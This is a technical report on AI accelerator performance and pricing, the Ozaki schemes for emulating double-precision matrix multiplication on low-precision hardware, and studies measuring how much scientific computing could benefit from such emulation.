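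MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark that MLCommons published in November, tests long agent sessions and measures both speed per user and total output. In provisional results, 32 Vera Rubin GPUs served 1,024 simultaneous requests to the model Kimi K3 and produced 41,414 tokens per second, or about 1,294 per GPU. Each user received about 50 tokens per second, and for 90% of requests the first token arrived within 4.7 seconds. The output per GPU is less than a tenth of Vera Rubin's implied Offline score on DeepSeek-R1. Response time accounts for only part of that gap, because the model is different and the conversations are much longer, but an Offline score is still a poor guide to the performance of a service for agents.

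AMD (2026) made a similar point in June about its older MI355X, writing that peak tokens per second alone is not the important question for a production service.

### Would the MI450X match this result?

AMD's figure is for the MI455X. The MI450X has the same arithmetic performance, bandwidth and links, so it should run at the same speed whenever its memory can hold the same batch. ServerNews reports that AMD presents the MI450X as a way to get the same throughput and response times at lower operating cost for workloads that fit in its memory.

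DeepSeek-R1 probably fits well enough. It has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so at 4.25 bits per parameter at least two MI450Xs would need to share a copy, which is no obstacle in a rack of 72. The model also compresses its stored context to about 35,000 numbers per token, roughly a seventh of what Llama 3.1 405B needs. At one byte per number, 100 GB would hold 2.8 million tokens, enough for more than 500 requests of 5,000 tokens on each GPU. An MI450X rack could come close to 21,333 tokens per second per GPU if AMD's test used batches of that size, but it would score lower if the test used the MI455X's extra memory for much larger batches. The estimate also assumes that the MI450X's memory sustains its higher speed.

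### Price, shipments and customers

AMD's product page gives 12 November 2026 as the MI450X's launch date, but the company has not published a price or an availability date. Peddie expects it to be a cheaper option than the MI455X for workloads that fit in 288 GB. Whether it is worth buying will depend on the size of the discount, because an operator who later needs longer contexts can't add memory to the chip.

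*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the cost of a Helios rack with MI455Xs at $5 million to $5.5 million, or $69,000 to $76,000 per GPU, including a share of the processors, switches and cooling. This is a press figure, not an AMD list price, and the companies that build the racks set their own prices. In July, AMD claimed that Helios delivers an estimated 30% more tokens per dollar than its main competitor. This claim is separate from the 30% lead in throughput that AMD claimed in November.

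AMD planned to begin Helios shipments late in the third quarter of 2026 and increase them in the fourth. TBR lists Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo, Supermicro, Bull, Sanmina and Wiwynn among the companies offering systems. Supermicro's systems began shipping in early November, according to Peddie.

Oracle's 50,000 GPUs would fill about 694 racks. At the price Mujtaba gives, they would cost roughly $3.5 billion to $3.8 billion, though a buyer that large would probably negotiate a discount. OpenAI is a larger customer. In October 2025, it agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD GPUs over several years, starting with one gigawatt of the "MI450" generation in the second half of 2026. Both agreements predate the 288 GB chip by about a year.

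The number of these GPUs that AMD has delivered is not public. AMD does not disclose unit sales or average prices for its accelerators, and it reports their revenue together with that of its server processors.

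## How low-precision hardware emulates double precision

Emulation depends on the ability of low-precision matrix circuits to multiply and add small integers without rounding error. The circuits for INT8, an 8-bit integer format, take inputs from −128 to 127 and add their products in a 32-bit register. No product exceeds 16,384 in size, so the register can hold the sum of about 131,000 products. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, too many for one INT8 value. Software therefore splits each number into several small integers, multiplies those exactly, and combines the products into an FP64 result.

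Both methods in use are named after Katsuhisa Ozaki, a mathematician at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Japan. Ozaki scheme I cuts a number into slices, as one might cut 1,234 into 12 and 34. Ozaki scheme II replaces a number with its remainders after division by several small numbers.

### Ozaki scheme I: slices

To multiply two matrices, the software scales them, splits them into slices, multiplies the slices and adds the results. Ozaki and three co-authors published the first slicing scheme in 2012. Their version used FP64 for the slices too, and other researchers later adapted it to low-precision circuits (Abdelfattah, Dongarra and colleagues, *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic*, 2025). An INT8 version followed in 2024.

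To scale the matrices, it finds the largest entry in each row of A and divides the row by the next power of two above that entry, so that every entry lies between −1 and 1. It scales each column of B the same way. Dividing by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so this step is exact. Each entry of the product combines one row of A with one column of B, so undoing the scaling takes only one multiplication per entry.

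Abdelfattah and colleagues illustrate the slicing with the row (1.5625, 8, −3.6875). Its largest entry is 8, so the software divides by 16. In binary, the scaled entries are 0.00011001, 0.1 and −0.00111011. Cutting them after every third bit gives three slices:

| Entry | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5625 | 000 | 110 | 010 |
| 8 | 100 | 000 | 000 |
| −3.6875 | −001 | −110 | −110 |

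The first slice of 1.5625 is empty because the 8 sets the scale for the whole row. An INT8 slice holds seven bits and a sign, so eight slices hold 56 bits, slightly more than FP64 needs.

The software then multiplies slices of A by slices of B, as in long multiplication. Cutting 1,234 and 5,678 into two-digit slices gives four products: 12 × 56, 12 × 78, 34 × 56 and 34 × 78. With their place values, they contribute 6,720,000, 93,600, 190,400 and 2,652, which add up to the exact answer, 7,006,652. Leaving out the 2,652 changes the answer by only 0.04%.

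Eight slices of each matrix make 64 pairs, and each pair needs a full matrix multiplication. But pairs of late slices contribute very little, so the software can keep only the pairs whose slice numbers add up to nine or less. The first slice of A is then multiplied by eight slices of B, the second by seven, and so on down to one, for a total of 36 products. The dropped pairs have place values at least 2⁵⁶ times smaller than the leading pair's, which puts them below the last bit of an FP64 result of similar size. Finally, the software adds the products in ordinary FP64 arithmetic and undoes the scaling.

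Nvidia's cuBLAS library usually needs only seven 8-bit slices. Its unsigned encoding gets about 55 bits out of them, which is enough for many real applications, according to *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026). Seven slices take 49 products, or 28 if the smallest are left out. The number of products still grows with the square of the number of slices, so each further gain in accuracy takes more computation than the last.

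### Ozaki scheme II: remainders

*Ozaki Scheme II* (Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura, 2025) introduced scheme II, in which the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of pieces. The software again scales each row of A and each column of B by a power of two, but this time it makes the entries large and drops their fractional parts. This produces two matrices of large integers, which the software must then multiply exactly using only small integers.

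The software chooses several small numbers, called moduli, no two of which share a common factor. It divides every large integer by each modulus and keeps the remainders. For each modulus, it multiplies the two matrices of remainders and takes remainders again. It then uses the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result from number theory, to rebuild the true product from these small results.

Take the dot product (12, 7)·(9, 11) = 108 + 77 = 185, with the moduli 5, 7 and 9:

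| Modulus | Remainders of (12, 7) | Remainders of (9, 11) | Dot product | Its remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (2, 2) | (4, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | (5, 0) | (2, 4) | 10 | 3 |
| 9 | (3, 7) | (0, 2) | 14 | 5 |

Dividing 185 by 5, 7 and 9 leaves the same remainders of 0, 3 and 5. By the theorem, no other whole number from 0 to 314 has these remainders, because 5 × 7 × 9 = 315. The software finds 185 by using a fixed weight for each modulus. The weight for 5 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 and 0 when divided by 7 or 9. The weights for 7 and 9 are 225 and 280. The weighted sum is 0 × 126 + 3 × 225 + 5 × 280 = 2,075, and subtracting 315 six times leaves 185.

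The example works only if the result cannot be negative. The remainders of −130 are also 0, 3 and 5, because it is 315 less than 185. If results may have either sign, the three moduli can identify only numbers from −157 to 157, which excludes 185. Adding 11 as a fourth modulus raises the product to 3,465 and extends the range to about 1,732 on either side of zero.

The rebuilding step needs high precision because the weighted sum has far more than 53 bits. The code by Ozaki and colleagues represents such numbers as pairs of FP64 values, so it still uses some native FP64 arithmetic. But it rebuilds each entry of the result only once, while multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows takes 4,096 multiplications per entry for every modulus. Converting and rebuilding therefore make up a smaller share of the work as the matrices grow.

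### Why FP64 accuracy takes 15 or 16 moduli

The number of moduli follows from the largest result they have to identify. Each entry of the product is a sum of k terms, where k is the inner dimension, the length of A's rows and B's columns. If no scaled integer exceeds m, the sum cannot exceed k × m². It can have either sign, which doubles the range:

product of the moduli > 2 × k × m²

To keep 53 bits, m must be about 2⁵³, so the product of the moduli must exceed 2¹⁰⁷ × k. An INT8 value can hold the remainders for moduli up to 256 if the software represents them as numbers from −128 to 127. Each modulus therefore adds at most eight bits to the product. Since no two moduli may share a factor, the list begins 256, 255, 253, 251, 247 and falls below 200 by the fourteenth entry.

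| INT8 moduli | Product of the moduli | Largest inner dimension with 53-bit integers |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 110.2 bits | 8 |
| 15 | 117.8 bits | about 1,760 |
| 16 | 125.4 bits | 131,072, the INT8 circuits' own limit |

Uchino and colleagues write that FP64 accuracy needs at least 14 moduli in principle, but 14 are enough only when the inner dimension is very small. Under the strict rule, matrices of realistic size need 15 or 16.

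The rule is pessimistic because it assumes that every entry is as large as possible. With a better estimate of the largest sum, the software can use fewer moduli, or keep more bits with the same number. Scheme II can estimate that sum in two modes. The fast mode uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The accurate mode rounds the entries up to small integers and multiplies those matrices, which usually gives a tighter limit but requires one extra matrix product. With 16 moduli, the accurate mode needs 17 INT8 products, less than half of the 36 that scheme I needs with eight slices.

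### The FP8 version and its 3r + 1 passes

Nvidia has sharply reduced INT8 performance on its newest chips. Uchino and colleagues list 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second for the B200 but only 150 for the B300 and 250 for Rubin. At 16 products per emulated multiplication, Rubin's INT8 circuits could deliver at most about 16 TFLOPS of emulated FP64, half of the chip's native FP64 rate. Rubin's FP8 rate is 70 times its INT8 rate, so emulation there has to use FP8.

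FP8 suits this method less well. Half the bits of the common FP8 format hold an exponent, which doesn't help store whole numbers in a fixed range. With four significant bits, the format can represent every integer from −16 to 16 but not 17. Remainders of that size allow moduli only up to 32, and the product of the eleven usable moduli is less than 48 bits long, but FP64 accuracy needs more than 107 bits.

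The solution is to use larger moduli and store each remainder in two parts, like a two-digit number: a high part h and a low part l, with the remainder equal to 16h + l. Multiplying two such numbers normally takes four products, but the Karatsuba method needs only three. To multiply 37 by 52, for example, it calculates 3 × 5 = 15, 7 × 2 = 14 and (3 + 7) × (5 + 2) = 70. The middle term is 70 − 15 − 14 = 41, and the answer is 1,500 + 410 + 14 = 1,924. For matrices, this replaces one multiplication with a few additions, which require much less computation.

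For some moduli, Uchino and colleagues found another way to avoid the fourth product. If the modulus is a square, such as 1,089 = 33², the software can split the remainders in base 33 instead of 16. The product of the two high parts is then multiplied by 33², which is the modulus itself, so it leaves no remainder and the software can skip it. Without Karatsuba's sums, both parts can use the full range of FP8, which allows larger moduli. The method uses six squares, from 1,089 down to 529, followed by ordinary moduli from 511 down.

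Each modulus thus takes three FP8 matrix multiplications, or passes. The accurate mode adds one pass to estimate the largest sum, so r moduli need 3r + 1 passes. Twelve moduli need 37 passes, and their product has 111.8 bits, slightly more than that of 14 INT8 moduli. The strict rule would require 13 moduli and 40 passes for inner dimensions up to about 13,700. But with normally distributed test data, Uchino and colleagues found that 12 moduli in accurate mode were enough to come close to the accuracy of cuBLAS with seven slices.

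| Method | Pieces per matrix | Low-precision products |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme I, INT8 | 8 slices | 64, or 36 without the smallest |
| Scheme I, FP8 | 11 slices | 121, or 66 without the smallest |
| Scheme II, INT8 | 16 moduli | 16 fast, 17 accurate |
| Scheme II, FP8 | 12 moduli | 36 fast, 37 accurate |

Formats other than FP8 would be worse on current hardware. The FP8 circuits add products in FP32, which can hold whole numbers exactly only up to 2²⁴, so sums with FP8 inputs stay exact for up to 65,536 terms. A 16-bit format could store a nine-bit remainder in one piece, but sums would stay exact for only 64 terms, and multiplications that short leave the hardware mostly idle. Three FP4 products could replace each FP8 product, but this would be faster only if FP4 ran more than three times as fast as FP8, and on Rubin it runs twice as fast.

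### Where a shared scale fails

Both schemes give all entries in a row or column one common scale, whereas every FP64 number has its own exponent. The difference matters when a row or column contains both large and small entries. For the row (1, 2⁻⁶⁰) and the column (1, 2⁶⁰), the true product is 1 × 1 + 2⁻⁶⁰ × 2⁶⁰ = 2, which native FP64 computes exactly.

Suppose the emulation keeps 53 bits for each vector, counted down from its largest entry. In the row (1, 2⁻⁶⁰), the largest entry is 1, so the bits reach down to 2⁻⁵² and 2⁻⁶⁰ becomes zero. In the column (1, 2⁶⁰), the largest entry is 2⁶⁰, so the bits reach down only to 2⁸ and the 1 becomes zero. The emulation then computes (1, 0)·(0, 2⁶⁰) = 0 instead of the exact answer, 2. Each lost entry is negligible beside its neighbour, but the dot product multiplies it by the largest entry in the other vector.

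A spread of 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, is extreme, but smaller spreads also lose some precision. With a spread of 2²⁰, the small entries would keep 33 of 53 bits, or about ten decimal digits instead of 16. If the spread comes from a choice of units, a programmer can correct it by rescaling. Multiplying the row's second entry by 2⁶⁰ and dividing the column's second entry by the same factor gives (1, 1)·(1, 1), which the emulation computes exactly. Rescaling works for whole matrices if the spread follows the same pattern in every row, but not if large and small entries are mixed irregularly.

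Using more bits also solves the problem, but it requires more slices in scheme I and more moduli in scheme II. Abdelfattah and colleagues warn that badly scaled rows of A or columns of B can make scheme I either inaccurate or inefficient, because the number of slices may become extremely large.

### What the error bounds guarantee

For scheme II, Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Error Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Emulation Using Ozaki-II Scheme*, proved a limit on the error of every entry in the result. It applies to the accurate mode with INT8 and inner dimensions up to 131,072. Its main part has the form

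error ≤ t × (sum of the row's entries × size of the column + size of the row × sum of the column's entries)

where the sums ignore signs, and each "size" is roughly the largest entry multiplied by a factor from the accurate mode's extra product. The number t is about 1 divided by the square root of 32 times the product of the moduli. Adding a modulus near 200 therefore makes this part of the limit about 14 times smaller. Eventually the ordinary rounding of the final FP64 result dominates, and further moduli bring no improvement.

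The error bound does not depend on the data being random or typical. But it scales with the largest entries in the row and column, and the true result may be far smaller than their product. For the example above, working through the published algorithm with 16 moduli gives the correct answer, 2. The extra product shows that the two large entries are never multiplied together, so the sum stays small and the software can use the spare range to keep 65 bits per entry instead of 53. If the spread grows from 2⁶⁰ to 2⁷⁰, the same algorithm returns 0, and the theorem allows an error of about 450. The user has to evaluate the bound to learn that this result is unreliable.

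For scheme I, Abdelfattah and colleagues derived their own bound and a way to estimate, with little computation, how many products are needed to reach a required accuracy. Their analysis also allows different numbers of slices for A and B, which saves work when only one of them is badly scaled.

Nvidia has used this kind of analysis to choose the number of bits automatically. Brower, Caday and Gunnels (2026), in *Providing Accuracy Guarantees for the Fixed-Point Emulation of Matrix Multiplication*, compare emulation with the classical error bound for native FP64. To first order, the two limits for a dot product of length k are

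native FP64: k × 2⁻⁵³ × (sum of the sizes of all the products)

emulation with b bits, where b is more than 53: k × 2⁻ᵇ × (largest entry of the row × largest entry of the column)

Setting them equal gives the number of bits that emulation needs. In the example, the largest entries multiply to 2⁶⁰ and the products add up to 2, so the ratio is 2⁵⁹ and emulation needs 59 extra bits, for a total of 112. These particular numbers would need only 61 bits because each has a single significant bit, but the formula has to cover any entries of similar size. By the strict rule, 112-bit integers would require about 30 INT8 moduli. A tight estimate of the sum reduces this to 22, still well above the usual 15 or 16.

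Calculating the ratio exactly for every row and column would take too much computation, so the software estimates it with a fast low-precision matrix product. It rounds the estimate conservatively, so it may use more bits than necessary but doesn't lose accuracy. When the multiplication requires too many bits, the software runs it on the native FP64 circuits instead. An older version of the estimate recorded only the largest and smallest exponent in each block of entries. It often failed on matrices with many zeros, so the software sent them to the native circuits unnecessarily. Brower and colleagues propose a replacement that avoids this problem.

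A build of cuBLAS with these automatic rules earned the top grade in every case on a benchmark designed to expose weaknesses in fixed-point methods, but it switched to native FP64 for the widest ranges. A fixed setting of 53 bits failed to earn the top grade. The guarantee therefore depends partly on the circuits that emulation is supposed to replace. On a B300, which has very little native FP64, multiplying a matrix that triggers this fallback would be very slow.

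Matching the classical bound means that the worst possible error is no larger than in native FP64. An individual result can still be less accurate, and a sum whose terms nearly cancel can be inaccurate with either method. Emulation can also be more accurate than native FP64, which has fixed precision, by using more bits. FP64 inputs usually contain rounding errors from earlier calculations, and these limit the useful accuracy of any product. Brower and colleagues show that about log₂ k − 1 further bits, where k is the inner dimension, bring the emulation's worst-case error down to that level. For k = 4,096, this means 11 bits, which require one or two more INT8 slices or about three more moduli.

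### NaN, infinity and signed zero

FP64 includes some special values. NaN ("not a number") marks an undefined result such as 0/0, and infinity marks a result too large to represent. FP64 also has two zeros, +0 and −0, which give different results in some operations. For example, dividing 1 by +0 gives plus infinity, while dividing 1 by −0 gives minus infinity.

Neither scheme naturally handles these values, since an integer has no pattern for NaN or infinity and only one zero. Ozaki and colleagues state that their method aims at FP64-like accuracy for ordinary finite matrices and does not reproduce every rule of the FP64 standard. They recommend handling the exceptions separately, for example by checking for them and switching to a native routine. Abdelfattah and colleagues assume in their analysis that the inputs contain no NaN, infinity or negative zero.

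NaN and infinity are useful warnings in a simulation. If one cell of a grid produces a NaN, native arithmetic passes it on to every result that depends on it, and the user notices. An emulation without a check could turn the NaN into an ordinary number and hide the failure. Checking the inputs adds little work because the software already reads every entry to find the scales. The software must also check the results, since a sum of finite products can exceed the FP64 range.

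### Nvidia's adoption

Nvidia has offered emulated DGEMM in cuBLAS since October 2025. Programs that already call this library for matrix products can use emulation without new algorithms. According to *Ozaki 2.5* (Matsuoka, 2026), public descriptions of the released version refer to scheme I, while cuEST, Nvidia's quantum-chemistry library, offers both schemes. Brower and colleagues' test version of cuBLAS uses scheme II, and they write that Nvidia plans to include scheme II in an upcoming release.

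Nvidia's specifications for Rubin also list 200 TFLOPS for emulated DGEMM, about six times the native rate of 33 TFLOPS. Matsuoka points out that the emulated figure is preliminary and that Nvidia has not published the algorithm, accuracy mode or matrix sizes behind it.

Rubin's other specifications narrow down which methods could reach Nvidia's figure of 200 TFLOPS. INT8 is far too slow on the chip with either scheme. At its peak FP8 rate, Rubin could make about 87 passes in the time that 200 TFLOPS allows for one emulated multiplication. That is enough for scheme II, which needs 37 passes, and for scheme I without the smallest products, which needs 66, but not for the full scheme I, which needs 121. Matsuoka considers scheme II on FP8 the natural candidate. If this is right, 200 TFLOPS would require less than half of the peak FP8 rate, which leaves time for converting the inputs and rebuilding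 the results.

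## Profiling scientific codes: how much work emulation can reach

The value of emulation depends on how much scientific computing consists of large matrix products. To investigate this, Świrydowicz and colleagues profiled eleven programs in 47 configurations on AMD's MI350X and MI355X. They measured the FP64 speed and arithmetic intensity of each kernel, a routine that runs on the GPU, and collected 131 kernel measurements in all.

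### The eleven programs

| Program | What it computes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| XSBench | neutron transport in a reactor, by random sampling | proxy application |
| TeaLeaf | heat conduction on a grid | proxy application |
| CloverLeaf | compressible flow on a fixed grid | proxy application |
| Laghos | compressible flow on a grid that moves with the material | proxy application |
| PENNANT | the same kind of flow on an irregular grid | proxy application |
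| Kripke | particle transport along a fixed set of directions | proxy application |
| LAMMPS | the motion of atoms and molecules | production code |
| CEED Bake-Off | the basic operations of high-order finite-element methods | benchmark |
| rocHPL | a large dense system of linear equations | benchmark |
| rocHPCG | a large sparse system of linear equations | benchmark |
| BabelStream | simple operations on long lists, to measure bandwidth | benchmark |

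A proxy application is a small program that imitates the main computation of a large scientific code. LAMMPS is the only program in the table that scientists routinely run for its results.

Świrydowicz and colleagues report that ten of the eleven have no dominant DGEMM kernel, though they set no threshold for "dominant". The exception is evidently rocHPL, AMD's version of HPL. Domke, Vatai and colleagues (2020) found in *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* that HPL spent 77% of its time in GEMM on an Intel server.

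Memory bandwidth limits most of the kernels on the MI355X, whose ridge point is about 9.8 operations per byte. That figure is the chip's peak FP64 rate divided by its memory bandwidth, using the 8 TB/s listed in Intersect360 Research's *Precision at Scale* (2025), a white paper that AMD sponsored.

### Kernels that would change sides

On chips with less FP64, arithmetic would limit many of these kernels. Świrydowicz and colleagues estimate that it would limit about 50 of the 131 on Nvidia's Rubin (ridge point 1.5) and about 100 on AMD's own AI chip, the MI455X (ridge point 0.21).

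These counts imply that about 50 kernels have intensities between 1.5 and 9.8, and about 50 more have intensities between 0.21 and 1.5. The remaining 30 or so are either below 0.21, like the simple loops in BabelStream, or above 9.8, where arithmetic already limits them on the MI355X. So at least 50 kernels, or 38% of the sample, would gain a real advantage from more FP64 than Rubin has, and at least as many would gain almost nothing.

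The projection has some weaknesses. The intensities come from the MI355X, and a chip with different caches would move a different amount of data for the same calculation. A kernel that spends its time waiting for scattered memory accesses may reach neither of the roofline's limits, and extra arithmetic capacity would not help it. Counting kernels also gives a routine that takes 1% of a program's time the same weight as one that takes 90%.

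### What native FP64 buys

For a kernel that performs I operations per byte, the roofline model gives the MI430X's advantage over Rubin as

ratio = min(288, 23.3 × I) / min(33, 22 × I)

The 288 TFLOPS is AMD's projection and the 33 is Nvidia's preliminary specification, both for vector arithmetic.

| Operations per byte | Rubin, TFLOPS | MI430X, TFLOPS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 1.06 |
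| 1.5 | 33.0 | 35.0 | 1.06 |
| 3.2 | 33.0 | 74.6 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 33.0 | 116.5 | 3.5 |
| 9.8 | 33.0 | 228.3 | 6.9 |
| 12.4 and above | 33.0 | 288.0 | 8.7 |

The 50 or so kernels that would go from memory-bound to compute-bound on Rubin have arithmetic intensities between 1.5 and 9.8, so the MI430X would run them between 1.06 and 6.9 times as fast as Rubin. Estimating how often real work falls in this range takes data from a whole machine. *System-Wide Roofline Profiling* (Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) uses hardware counter readings taken every second throughout July 2024 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US research computing centre NERSC. The data cover more than 135,000 jobs and 650 applications on some 6,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs.

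The median intensity of FP64 vector arithmetic was 3.2 operations per byte, and 38% of the measurements were above the A100's ridge point of about 6.2. On paper, half of the samples would run at least 2.3 times as fast on an MI430X as on Rubin, and 38% would run at least 4.4 times as fast. These measurements are better evidence for AMD's argument than AMD's own sample, because they cover everything users ran and no vendor chose the programs. Emulation cannot help here either, since the measurements exclude the matrix circuits.

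Austin and colleagues also profiled single benchmarks, which show how widely the gain would vary:

- MILC, which simulates the particles inside atomic nuclei, did its FP64 work far below the A100's ridge point. It would probably gain little beyond the 6% difference in bandwidth.
- LAMMPS did its FP64 vector work above the A100's ridge point, so it could gain a factor of 4.4 or more on that part.
- BerkeleyGW calculates the electronic properties of materials in two stages. One of them, Sigma, used only FP64 vector arithmetic, at very high intensity. It could come close to the full factor of 8.7.

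A later study of the same machine is less favourable to emulation. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analysed 75,703 jobs from March 2025 and classed 88% of FP64 samples as limited by memory, leaving 12% above the ridge point, compared with 38% in the earlier study. The workload may have changed, but the methods also differ. Cankur and colleagues had one sample every ten seconds, which smooths out short bursts of arithmetic. Austin and colleagues discarded the roughly 15% of samples in which every floating-point counter read zero, because they had seen false zeros in calibration tests. Cankur and colleagues list no such filter, and without one, those samples would count as limited by memory.

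Cankur and colleagues found that in jobs that used only FP64 vector arithmetic, the GPUs were running a kernel 36% of the time on average. A faster chip shortens the kernels but not the gaps between them, so whole jobs would gain much less than the table suggests.

### Where "less than 10%" comes from

The estimate of less than 10% by Świrydowicz and colleagues refers to the "HPC ecosystem". Kampman reported that AMD presented it at SC26 as a share of HPC workloads. It is unclear from either wording whether the figure is a share of programs, machine time or arithmetic operations, which can differ greatly. The study does not show the calculation, but one program in eleven is about 9%.

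If that is the basis, it is a weak one. The eleven programs are not a random sample of scientific software, because AMD's employees chose them. Even in a random sample, one hit in eleven would be compatible with a true share from below 1% to about 41%, at the 95% confidence level. Three of the eleven simulate compressible flow and none simulates the electrons in a molecule or a solid, so the selection suits national laboratories that study reactors and weapons better than it suits a centre with many chemists. It also gives BabelStream, which only tests memory, the same weight as LAMMPS.

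In the Intersect360 Research white paper, Scott Atchley of Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimates that more than 99% of the laboratory's applications need more than 32-bit precision to get a correct answer. This is a strong case for FP64 accuracy, but emulated matrix products can also have that accuracy. The white paper gives no measured share for vector operations, which emulation cannot speed up.

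### Independent measurements of GEMM's share

Domke and colleagues profiled 77 benchmarks and proxy applications on an Intel server and found that only ten used GEMM or passed dense linear algebra to a library. They wanted to know whether general-purpose processors should include matrix circuits at all. They had no accelerator to sell, and most of them worked at Japanese research institutes. One of them, Matsuoka, now argues for emulation.

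| Benchmark | Field | Time in GEMM |
|---|---|---|
| HPL | dense linear equations | 76.8% |
| Laghos | compressible flow | 41.2% |
| milc and dmilc | particle physics | 40.2% and 35.6% |
| NTChem | quantum chemistry | 25.8% |
| botsspar | sparse linear equations | 18.9% |
| bt331 | fluid dynamics | 14.2% |
| socorro | electronic structure | 9.5% |
| Nekbone | fluid dynamics | 4.6% |

The tenth, mVMC, spent 14% of its time in higher-level dense routines. Averaged over all 77 programs, GEMM took 3.5% of the running time, and HPL alone accounts for almost a third of that average. By this measure, emulation can reach even less of the work than AMD's figure of less than 10% suggests.

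Laghos spent 41% of its time in GEMM in this table, but in AMD's study it is one of the ten programs in which Świrydowicz and colleagues found no dominant DGEMM. Both results may be right, because Laghos can either build matrices for its grid elements or do the same calculation without them, and GPU runs often use the second method. Domke and colleagues also say Laghos was the only proxy application in their sets that was not highly optimised.

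Emulation may not help even a code that spends a large share of its time in GEMM. The matrices that milc multiplies describe the nuclear force and are only three by three. Converting matrices that small would take far more work than emulation could save in arithmetic.

Benchmarks don't reflect how much machine time different programs use in practice, so Domke and colleagues examined a year of records from the K computer, then Japan's leading supercomputer. Programs that contained a GEMM function used 53.4% of the node hours for which the researchers had data (a node hour is one hour on one of the machine's computers). This is an upper limit on the share of time spent in GEMM, since a program can contain the function and spend almost no time in it.

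A better estimate comes from using a few proxy applications to represent whole fields and weighting each field by its machine time. By this estimate, dense linear algebra took about 7.1% of the K computer's node hours, which is the share that infinitely fast matrix circuits would have saved. But the figure is sensitive to the choice of proxies. Materials science had used 45% of the machine, and the three programs that represented it, for fluid flow, molecular motion and particle physics, did no measurable matrix multiplication (GEMM). If materials science had spent as large a share of its time in dense algebra as NTChem, the total would have been about 19%.

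The counters on Perlmutter give a much higher share. Austin and colleagues estimated how all floating-point operations divided among the types of circuit:

| Circuit | Share of operations |
|---|---|
| FP32 vector | 35.9% |
| FP64 vector | 33.4% |
| Matrix (tensor cores) | 30.2% |
| FP16 vector | 0.5% |

The counter for the matrix circuits does not record the number format. Austin and colleagues attributed the circuits' work to FP64 because they would expect 16-bit matrix work to come with 16-bit vector arithmetic, which was rare. If they are right, matrix circuits did nearly half of all FP64 operations, about five times AMD's figure.

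The share of time is lower than the share of operations because the A100's matrix circuits are twice as fast as its vector circuits. At peak rates, the matrix work would take about 31% of the time spent on FP64 arithmetic. The median intensity of the matrix samples was only 0.2 operations per byte, while a large matrix product should reach hundreds. In their conference slides, Austin and colleagues put "why?!" beside this number and called the results preliminary. Very small matrices could explain the low figure, as could seconds in which a short matrix product shared the GPU with heavy memory traffic from other work. If small matrices are the reason, emulation would reach much less of the work than the operation count suggests.

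Counting jobs gives a figure in between. Cankur and colleagues found that 44% of Perlmutter's jobs used FP64 vector circuits and no other floating-point circuits, while 18% used both FP64 vector and matrix circuits. So about 29% of these FP64 jobs used matrix circuits to any noticeable extent. The threshold was as low as 0.5% average activity, so many of those jobs may do little matrix work. For the other 71%, emulation has essentially nothing to replace, unless programmers can recast the work as matrix products.

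### Electronic-structure codes

Quantum chemistry and materials science use GEMM the most. Their programs calculate how electrons are arranged in a molecule or a solid. Each electron responds to all the others, so the program starts from a guess, computes the electrons' states, updates the guess and repeats until the result stops changing. *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026) explains that each round transforms and multiplies dense matrices, and that in more accurate methods such as GW, multiplying large matrices of complex numbers (ZGEMM) dominates the work.

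These programs use a lot of machine time. VASP, which models materials, used 19.8% of NERSC's node hours in 2018, the most of any code, according to *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020). Six others, CP2K, Quantum Espresso, NWChem, BerkeleyGW, Q-Chem and FHI-aims, bring the total to 26.6%. AMD's sample includes none of the seven. If they spent an average of 38% of their time in GEMM, they alone would bring GEMM's share of NERSC's machine time above 10%. They may not reach that average, because VASP also spends much of its time on Fourier transforms and other work.

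Measured shares vary with the program, the problem and the hardware. For MuST, a code for alloys and other materials, *Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2024) reports that ZGEMM took 83 seconds on a CPU, or 65% of the running time. Moving it to a GPU cut this to 18.3 seconds, or 29% of the new running time, and made the whole program about twice as fast. For a different MuST test, *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture with OpenMP First-Touch Style Data Movement* (2025) reports that ZGEMM and a related matrix routine took about 2,080 of 2,318 seconds, or 90%.

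*A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration of Ab Initio Electronic Structure Calculations* (2026) describes tools that intercept a program's calls to its matrix library and redirect them to emulated versions, without changing the program's code.

A program can also benefit when GEMM takes less than half of its time. Kawai, Ozaki and Ōno (2026), in *GPU acceleration of the numerical-atomic-orbital DFT code OpenMX with GEMMul8*, put scheme II into an electronic-structure program and timed complete runs. (Taisuke Ozaki, a physicist, is not the Ozaki the schemes are named after.) They used a GeForce RTX 5080, a consumer GPU with less than 1 TFLOPS of native FP64.

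For a crystal of 216 silicon atoms, GEMM made up an estimated 55% of the diagonalisation, the step that finds the electrons' states. The timings imply that this was roughly 37% of the whole run. Emulation made the run 1.54 times as fast, close to the limit of about 1.58 if matrix products took no time at all. Across eight test cases, complete runs became 1.03 to 1.81 times as fast. On an H100, a data-centre GPU with far more native FP64, the diagonalisation time changed by only about 2% in either direction. Emulation is more useful on GPUs with a low native FP64 rate because GEMM takes a larger share of the time there.

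Some GEMM in numerical software involves small matrices. Matsuoka recorded the matrix sizes in six solver configurations. In a dense LU factorisation, the core of HPL, only 1% of the matrix work had an average dimension of 256 or less. The figure was 50% for a QR factorisation, another standard way to split a matrix, and 100% for LOBPCG, a method for finding a few eigenvalues of a large sparse matrix. Emulation would have to be fast on small matrices to be of much use for LOBPCG.

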